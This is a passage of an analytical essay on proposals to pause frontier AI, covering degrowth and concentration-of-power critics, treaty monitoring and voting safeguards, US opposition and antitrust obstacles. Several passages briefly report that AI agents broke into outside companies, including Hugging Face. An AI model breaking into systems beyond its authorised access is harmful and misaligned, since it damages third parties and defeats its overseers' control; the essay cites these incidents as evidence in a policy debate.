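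Their most concrete limits are resource caps. A government could restrict the energy that data centres use or set "compute budgets", and high taxes could make wasteful uses of AI unprofitable. Such caps could restrict AI severely, but they are not a pause. According to the paper's own data, the energy efficiency of the best AI chips doubles about every 23 months. If that trend and the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms both continued for five years, and operators always used the newest chips, three rules would have very different effects:

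| Rule | Effective training power after five years | Energy used by data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed energy cap | About 1,500 times today's | Unchanged |
| Fixed compute budget | About 240 times today's | Falls to about a sixth |
| MIRI's draft treaty, if its research limits work | Still below the treaty's ceiling | No direct limit |

An energy cap would satisfy someone who worries about power stations but do little for someone who worries about superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would address the worry about superintelligence but do little about power stations, because companies could keep using more electricity to run their existing models, as long as they could get the chips.

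O'Neill and colleagues want people to treat AI as a global commons, a resource that belongs to everyone. They recommend polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies share authority, as "an alternative to both centralised control and market mechanisms". This is the closest they come to rejecting a strong central regime. But they also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Such a laboratory would concentrate a great deal of power and continue to build AI.

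They say nothing about a pause or a moratorium. They would favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that act on their own. They also expect human-level AI to arrive, and suggest that it could help societies plan how to meet everyone's needs, with citizens choosing among the options by direct democracy. A permanent ban on human-level AI would rule out this use. A temporary pause would fit their view better, especially as they think AI could pose a greater existential risk than climate change.

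### McQuillan's "decomputing"

Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths, University of London, assumes the opposite about what AI can do. In *Beyond AI* (September 2026), he described AI as a symptom of deeper contradictions and said it can't deliver on its promises. That is hard to reconcile with models that write most of Anthropic's code, or with agents that broke into outside companies. But if he were right, a treaty against superintelligence would guard against something nobody can build, while data centres went on consuming land, water and electricity.

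McQuillan's alternative, decomputing, combines degrowth with the view that political choices are built into technologies. He wants people to undo automation where it harms them and to build convivial replacements based on care. People's councils would make the decisions. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he explains that a council could grow out of a union branch, a parent-teacher association or an activist group, and would put Vetter's questions to each new technology. He cites the occupied GKN factory in Italy, where workers switched from making lorry axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

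McQuillan openly distrusts regulators. He wants local assemblies to resist new data centres themselves instead of "fruitlessly appealing to existing authorities to follow the rules". His main example is DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for Donald Trump in 2025. In his account, a few young men took over government payment and personnel systems very quickly because the state had centralised and digitised them. They then used a language model to help review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days.

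McQuillan's reasoning extends naturally to a treaty, though he does not discuss one. Under MIRI's draft, a future authoritarian government would inherit records of every large chip cluster and of where AI researchers work. McQuillan also argued in *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (April 2026) that liberal campaigns for digital sovereignty, meaning national control over digital technology, end up helping "technofascism". He would be unlikely to trust the same states with control over everyone's AI.

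His councils can only act locally, however. A parent-teacher association can keep a chatbot out of a school, and a town assembly may be able to stop a data centre, but neither can find out whether a company on another continent is secretly training a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks such a model could kill people everywhere needs some kind of international check, which decomputing does not provide.

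Other critics worry that campaigns against AI accept too much of the industry's story. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protests against "AI" as a single force reinforce corporate hype, because the word does not refer to any one thing. This objection applies more to slogans than to MIRI's draft, which regulates chips and training runs above stated thresholds. The Green European Journal's *A Socio-Ecological Vision for AI* lists three myths behind the present enthusiasm: that technology alone can solve our deepest problems, that its advance is inevitable, and that it will surpass human intelligence. A treaty contradicts the second, but countries have little reason to sign one unless they take seriously the possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence.

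### Reasons to oppose a strong regime

The most basic objection is that a halt to training would leave the drive for growth intact. Investors who could no longer fund larger models would look for returns elsewhere, perhaps in robots, wider use of existing models or something unrelated to AI. Someone who blames growth for the ecological crisis would see little improvement. The 2022 text *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?* calls AI governance a "timid idea" because it accepts in advance what people are already being subjected to. That complaint, that regulation is too weak, might lead someone to ignore a treaty rather than campaign against it.

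Decolonial Futures, a collective with members from the Global South, makes a related criticism from outside the degrowth movement. In *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown*, it shares many of the fears behind shutdown campaigns but calls AI "a symptom, not the source" of exploitation. It objects above all to shaming people who use AI, arguing that shame drives use underground and hides how AI may bring some relief to people whom universities and bureaucracies have long excluded. It also argues that companies and armed forces would carry on even if the public stopped using AI.

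A treaty would avoid much of this criticism, since it would bind those companies and armed forces and let individuals keep their chatbots. But Decolonial Futures also objects that shutdown campaigns assume democratic institutions still have power over the people who control technology. If the group is right, a treaty might never come about, or might not restrain anyone powerful. Its members also refuse to let others dictate how they relate to AI, but they are addressing companies and boycotters, not treaty negotiators.

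A strict pause would also freeze the AI industry under its current ownership. O'Neill and colleagues want to turn the core AI labs into non-profit bodies under collective ownership and encourage cooperatives. Under MIRI's draft, a cooperative founded in 2028 would have to train its first model with less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4, while OpenAI and Google went on selling models far more powerful than GPT-4. The draft's ban on research into cheaper training would make this worse, because a library or a village would need cheaper methods to train a useful model of its own. Degrowth supporters who admire open-source software have good reason to resist that ban, although none of the writers above mentions it.

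They might also dislike the people in charge. O'Neill and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to give people other than experts a say in AI policy, whereas MIRI's treaty relies on technical staff, intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, military strikes. McQuillan wants to avoid opening the way to an "authoritarian turn or war economy", and he might see a treaty enforced by bombing data centres as both. Liberals and libertarians also object to concentrated power, but a degrowth supporter could accept a very strict limit on AI if ordinary people had chosen it.

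Finally, post-growth scholars generally want the Global South to catch up while rich countries consume less, and *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation and high human well-being* lists "north–south convergence" as one of its five core principles. If AI brings large benefits, MIRI's treaty could keep them unequally distributed for decades because it gives the United States and China a privileged position. The principle comes from work on climate policy, so applying it to AI is again an inference.

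### Reasons to support one

A growth critic who expects human-level AI soon has a strong reason to accept an imperfect treaty. In *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), written for a group that advocates a steady-state economy, Dave Rollo blames the pursuit of growth for AI's reckless development and warns that people may soon replace themselves as the most intelligent species on Earth. Post-growth reform is unlikely to come before human-level AI, because no country has adopted a post-growth economy and the scholars who set out its five principles expect strong political opposition. If O'Neill and colleagues are even roughly right about the speed of AI, someone who insists on changing the economic system before limiting AI will probably not achieve either in time.

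A treaty could also protect some of what degrowth advocates want. The exemption for specialised research in MIRI's draft is close to O'Neill and colleagues' preference for tool AI. They also blame much of the danger on an arms race between companies, which the treaty would weaken. Its council could cap the yearly output of AI chips, which might slow the building of data centres, though the treaty wasn't designed for that.

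The argument about inequality can also support a pause. O'Neill and colleagues warn that human-level AI could centralise geopolitical power and create a form of "algorithmic colonialism". If a few American and Chinese companies would otherwise pull further ahead every year, a freeze would benefit countries like Kenya or Bolivia by keeping the gap from growing. An agreement that gave those countries a vote and a share of the benefits would be better still.

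Latouche's moratorium is the movement's clearest precedent for an AI pause. He wrote before modern AI, so nobody can cite him as a supporter of a treaty on AI training, but a pause on frontier AI would be a small part of what he asked for. Illich proposed a speed limit for a similar reason. Both men wanted society to decide how powerful or fast its tools should become, and a successful pause would show that it can. Interest in applying degrowth to AI is growing. In October 2026, Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange published "The case for AI degrowth" in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and DegrowthUK (2026) shared the article under the tag "No_AI".

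### Is a pause itself a kind of degrowth?

Some people who follow both debates see a double standard. Opponents of an AI pause say that AI is good and that stopping it is impossible anyway. Many people who worry about extinction from AI find this reply lazy, yet they dismiss degrowth in almost the same words. Both proposals ask people in rich countries to give up something profitable now to prevent a possible catastrophe later, and both face the objection that any country that goes first will lose out to its competitors.

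The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who has rejected degrowth without looking at the arguments, but it does not show that a pause and degrowth deserve the same answer. Whether each catastrophe is likely, and whether the proposed remedy would prevent it, are separate factual questions. Someone can support a pause and oppose degrowth because they think AI is likely to escape human control and clean energy will make further growth sustainable. Someone who disagrees on both points can oppose a pause and support degrowth.

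The two policies also restrict different things. Degrowth reduces a rich country's total use of energy and materials, while a pause stops a small number of companies from training frontier models. If the world economy grew by 3 percent a year during a ten-year pause, output would end up about a third larger. Conversely, a country could cut its electricity use by 30 percent while the share going to data centres rose from 1.5 to 5 percent. That country would have achieved considerable degrowth, but its data centres would use more than twice as much electricity as before.

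Degrowth and an AI pause also have very different costs. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so an equal division would give each person roughly $14,000. That is below the US poverty line for someone living alone, and critics conclude that degrowth would make nearly everyone in rich countries poor. Its supporters answer that money goes further in poorer countries, that good public services reduce how much income people need, and that they want to cut only the less necessary production. Whoever is right, a pause on frontier training does not require most households to consume less than they do now.

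A pause could shrink the economy by accident. So much of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI that a sudden halt might cause a crash and then a recession. Degrowth advocates want a planned reduction that protects jobs and shares out what remains, so they would not count a recession as success. Recessions usually hurt the poorest first and make governments desperate for growth.

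## Why do critics of concentrated power object?

Some opponents of a global pause distrust whoever would hold the power to stop AI, whether that is a world body, a national government or the AI companies. They don't want to speed AI up, and they don't object to economic growth. Open-source developers mostly reject limits on building and sharing models. Many AI ethics researchers want stricter limits than the companies have offered, as long as elected governments set them.

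### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published seven years before his paper on when to launch superintelligence, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, someone would eventually have destroyed a city.

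Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

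The remedy depends on who can use the technology. If any individual can, Bostrom sees little alternative to near-total surveillance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer decides whether to send the police. At $140 per person a year, this would cost about $1.1 trillion, or just under 1 percent of world output. If only states and other powerful actors can use it, watching ordinary people helps much less, and the world needs an authority that can make governments keep an agreement.

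Only a few companies and states can train a frontier model today, so a pause mainly needs a body that can bind them. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible on a home computer, AI would become more like a bomb that anyone could make from glass and a battery.

Bostrom concedes that both surveillance and world government could go badly wrong. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a world government would be a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Governments might also have to build the surveillance system before they needed it, because a new danger could give only days or hours of warning. Even if they left the system switched off, they would have created the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

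Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Thiel fears this readiness to trade freedom for safety. Bostrom doesn't endorse the panopticon, though. He offers one reason in its favour and leaves open whether it would be good on balance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticised his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and a commenter replied that Bostrom would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism.

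### Critics who reject limits on building and sharing AI

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models, fear that safety rules will favour large firms. If a licence to train models cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and security, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, but a university lab with a budget of $5 million would have to stop training models.

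Rules on release are a bigger problem for these critics. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A law that required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model would therefore, in effect, ban open release. In October 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an open letter whose signatories called the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

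A limit on the largest training runs would hurt open-source developers, even though few of them could afford such a run. Many of them adapt models that large companies train and give away, such as DeepSeek-V3, and a training cap would stop the supply of better ones. Their position is also harder to defend because a model released by mistake cannot be recalled.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offer the most developed alternative to limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They argue that if AI is similar, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. They prefer resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm) to nonproliferation (keeping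 a dangerous technology in few hands).

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, where he asked whether AI was normal and concluded that its risks were not. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A pause treaty would meet the first two criteria, but not the third if legislatures debated and ratified it.

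Their main practical objection is that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI's core techniques are widely known, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such limits to say where they would stop.

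Kapoor and Narayanan agree with MIRI that a cap on training alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. MIRI's proposal would therefore restrict research too, which is unlikely to reassure critics of concentrated power. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude instead that governments shouldn't start imposing such limits.

The argument about rivals works better against restrictions in one country than against a global pause. If American companies kept improving their models but could not release them, foreign developers would reach the same level a few months later. If nobody could train beyond today's level, the followers would catch up and then stop too. Frontier training also has a physical bottleneck in advanced chips, even if copying a finished model does not. Kapoor and Narayanan persuasively reply that one breakthrough in cheap training could break the regime when society had done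 little to prepare. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan similarly warned that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden.

Resilience would mean helping hospitals, schools and power grids find security flaws in their software, paying people who report them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom also recommends tighter tracking of dangerous biological materials, so people who disagree about global government could still agree on much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has been poor at.

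A well-defended hospital is safer from both human and AI attackers, but such defences might not hold against a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly doubt that one will appear suddenly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the "normal technology" view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by frontier AI agents. If later agents passed such tests, the discontinuity would look much closer, and the case against limits would be weaker by Narayanan's own standard.

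A different objection comes from the American right. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety evaluators to the people who moderated social media, and warns that partisan experts will use government ties to become overseers of technology. Some of its evidence is about the evaluators' politics, such as one chief executive's support for open borders, and shows little about whether they can test a model. Still, officials who judge a chatbot's answers could punish opinions they dislike, and would have far more opportunity to do so than officials who count chips.

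### Critics who want stronger public limits

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected within days. They called the letter fearmongering about imaginary digital minds, and said companies were meanwhile exploiting workers, taking people's data and centralising power. They supported regulation and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and labour.

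Critics also commonly complain that warnings of extinction advertise AI companies' products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". PauseAI, which sells nothing, has also been accused of adding to the hype, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). A warning can be both good advertising and true, so the complaint doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. Loss of control has also become harder to dismiss as imaginary since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ethics researchers still have a point about priorities, because a treaty that prevented extinction could leave the exploitation of workers untouched.

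Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. In a 2024 statement, they asked for enforceable laws requiring companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them. Such laws could be stricter than a pause on training, because a pause would leave existing products on sale. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that safety evaluators are independent enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Myers West argued that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over decisions about acceptable risk that need democratic debate. If so, evaluators who share a company's idea of what is dangerous may overlook the same dangers as the company, even if it doesn't pay them.

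Karpf has similar doubts about the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it and the fines are enormous. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

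METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been Anthropic's main evaluator so far. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

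Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and that METR would publish its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) first tested this arrangement three weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The public therefore learned what METR had concluded, but little about why. A government inspector might also have to protect trade secrets, but the company would not decide which ones.

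The assessment also gave Karpf's side some support. Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), although Amodei had been asking the whole industry to slow down. The two-firm example shows why a company might speed up even if it sincerely wants a slowdown, which is why the public shouldn't rely on sincerity.

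These critics would have the state oversee AI. Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points to drug companies, which must run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. Governments can be slow to act, however. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law.

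Someone with these views could support a pause ordered by a legislature and enforced by public inspectors. But they would have reason to look closely at who the inspectors were, because an international technical body would have to recruit from the same small field as METR and the labs.

### Would unrestrained AI concentrate power more?

Supporters of a pause answer that AI itself is the greater threat to freedom. Matilda da Rui of PauseAI told Shaastra that AI is becoming "an extremely centralised form of power". She worries that people who lose their economic role will also lose their political influence. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose AI could do all that work would need the cooperation of far fewer people. A body that can only forbid AI training would be frightening in some ways, but it couldn't run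 an economy or an army without people.

Open-source developers would spread the technology so widely that nobody could monopolise it. This works only partly, because releasing a model openly does not redistribute the chips needed to run it. If everyone has the same model, a hobbyist with one suitable machine can run one copy, while a company with a million such machines can run a million.

The comparison also depends on whether the leading developers gain a lasting lead over their rivals. If rivals keep matching them within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, competition limits their power and a control regime looks like the bigger danger. If AI that improves AI gives one developer a lead of several years, doing nothing could produce the single point of failure that Bostrom feared from a world government. A regime led by the two countries already ahead would preserve much of the present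 concentration of power, but it might prevent a more extreme one.

Bostrom adds that a surveillance project that well-meaning people design carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could pre-empt a worse one that governments would throw together in a crisis. The same could be true of an AI treaty, since few legislators would spend months debating limits on inspectors' powers after an AI disaster.

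### Safeguards against abuse of a regime

A narrow treaty would regulate only large training runs. It could forbid governments to use inspection data for policing or tax collection. Bostrom calls one version of this "structured transparency", in which each decision-maker sees only the information they need. An inspector checking for secret training might see a data centre's power use and network traffic, but not its code or its customers' conversations. But a narrow treaty leaves algorithm research alone, so its limits get easier to evade every year.

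Narrow monitoring can still work for a while. Suppose a pause bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors watch only sites with more than 1,000 H100 chips. By MIRI's estimate of chip speed, a hidden cluster just below that size would need a little over three years to reach the limit. Because algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a cheat who waited two years could match the same run in about four months. The fastest strategy would be to wait a little over a year and then train for eleven months, so nobody using such a cluster could finish until about two years into the pause. Under MIRI's much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cluster would need only 12 days, so governments enforcing a stricter limit have to watch smaller clusters.

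Those figures are a reason for a sunset clause, under which the treaty ends on a fixed date unless its members renew it. If the chance that someone captures the regime and abuses it is 1 percent a year, the risk is about 5 percent over five years and 39 percent over fifty. Expiry limits the time in which a takeover could happen but does little after one, since a tyrant can ignore the date. It would help if the means of enforcement also expired, for example if inspectors' funding and legal immunity ended on that date.

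Multilateral voting makes abuse harder by requiring several members to agree. Suppose five members vote independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of supporting a justified action and a 20 percent chance of supporting an abusive one:

| Votes needed | Chance that a justified action passes | Chance that an abusive action passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
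| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

A simple majority works well because the members make mistakes independently. If three of them were close allies who always voted together, they would decide every vote, and the chance of abuse would return to 20 percent. Unanimity protects people best from an overbearing regime, but it would block two in three justified actions, which could be fatal if one of them concerned a secret superintelligence project. So no voting rule can satisfy both people who mainly fear tyranny and people who mainly fear extinction.

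Critics object that the records collected to enforce a treaty would outlast it. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", even if officials had used it properly for years. A treaty could require inspectors to destroy their files when it expired. That would matter most for lists of AI researchers, which a short pause would not need if it monitored only large data centres.

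## Why does the US government resist an imposed slowdown?

MIRI's draft treaty would need the United States to lead it, but the Trump administration has turned down far milder measures. Officials want to keep America's lead over China and expect AI to drive economic growth. They also distrust global governance and doubt that the worst predictions will come true. They have welcomed companies' voluntary safety checks but resisted an approval process for new models and an antitrust exemption that would let rival companies agree on a delay.

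### Staying ahead of China

The administration has described AI as a race since it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan calls winning "a national security and economic imperative", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it. He answered that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". Three days earlier he had dismissed fears of extinction outright. His remarks came in the same month as a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping.

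Trump's argument about China depends on his view of the risks. If people can always control the AI they build, the country with the best AI gains a great deal and a slowdown only helps its rival. If people might lose control, the leading country could be the first to suffer, and a lead of a few months would be worth less than a joint delay. Better verification could persuade someone who accepts the danger but opposes a slowdown because they expect China to cheat, but it would not persuade Trump while he believes there is no danger to prevent.

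### Growth and "global governance"

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in February 2026 that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, which he put at three times the cost of the first Moon landing (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The planned spending equals about 2 percent of American economic output. Stopping frontier training would put much of that investment at risk.

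Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He thinks each country should make its own rules, mostly by updating existing ones for particular uses and industries. He also thinks international forums such as the UN's keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". Like Andreessen, he compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades. He shares some of Thiel's worry about tyranny, and warned that centralised management in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" more likely.

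He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The point about developing countries is a fair objection to MIRI's treaty, which would deny most countries the right to train frontier models. But he proposes that these countries build national AI systems from American chips and models, with help from American loans and a volunteer "Tech Prosperity Corps". A country that did so would still depend on the United States for the next generation of chips, even if it owned its data centre.

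The export programme gives the administration another reason to dislike a treaty. MIRI's draft would restrict the sale of AI chips abroad, and Kratsios was in New Delhi to sell them. Early in Trump's second term, the administration had repealed limits on AI exports that placed countries like India in what Kratsios called "a supposed second tier". So part of the lead that officials want to protect is American companies' share of the world market, which the companies could lose even if their models stayed the most capable.

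### Sacks's answer to the companies

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. He replied to Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He refused to support the antitrust waiver and the approval process for new models that they wanted from the government, and accused them of wanting the waiver "so you can form a cartel".

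Sacks thinks the market and the courts already give companies enough reason to be careful. In a post excerpted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He argued that after the attack on Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

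Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. But in the two-firm example, a firm that slows down while its rival races loses more than half its expected earnings, which is why the companies want to act together. His advice to "agree" not to build superintelligence would expose them to the antitrust law that he does not want to suspend.

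Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for, but it deters less when the damage could exceed the company's worth, and nobody could enforce it after an extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would expect to profit from a release that earned $50 billion, although the expected damage to everyone else is several times larger.

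Constantin also points out that Europe has gone further than the United States with Sacks's preferred remedy. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the developer was careless. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the classic example, but an agreement to improve products more slowly can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Violations can lead to prison, and customers who win a lawsuit collect three times their losses.

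A company might defend a joint slowdown by arguing that it makes people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers said that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that judges may weigh whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but that only Congress can excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

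On 18 September four customers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

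It is hard to predict whether the plaintiffs will win. Four executives who each say publicly that they favour slower progress may not have agreed on anything specific, and the plaintiffs also have to show that customers lost something. But if a court found that 50 million subscribers had each overpaid by $5 a month for a year, the companies would owe $9 billion, because US antitrust law triples damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the companies to stop talking to one another.

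The officials who could reassure the companies have been mostly unsympathetic. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking personally and left AI policy to Trump (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies can't expect a different answer from an independent regulator, because a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Another senior American official was more open that month, wanting to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust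 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This suspicion extends beyond the right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, called the request a ruse.

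The companies can probably do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for it than the debate over an exemption suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they may jointly lobby for a law. Sharing safety test results is much less legally risky than agreeing on a release date. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing principles could already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

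A president who wanted a slowdown would have other options. The Defense Production Act allows the government to protect voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust suits when national defence requires them, and federal officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is doubtful that an agreement to slow AI development would qualify, and the administration has shown no interest in trying. A law that made every company wait 60 days would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree on anything with their rivals. Sacks opposes both the waiver and the approval process, so any company that slows down does so at its own expense.

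### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese company signed.

In the opening statement, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That matches Sacks's view, since it makes safety a task for each company rather than something they must achieve together. The text, much of which webindia123 reproduced in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), then commits them to "four layers of controls and audits" and regular meetings:

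| Part | What each company promises | What it still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from hacking other systems | Which findings would stop a training run or a release |
| Second layer | To give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | The team's size, budget and rank |
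| Third layer | To have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls | Whom to hire, and how much to publish |
| Fourth layer | To have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure staff fix the faults | Which directors sit on it, and how much risk they accept |
| Meetings | To meet the other companies regularly and update safety standards | Whether to adopt a standard it dislikes |

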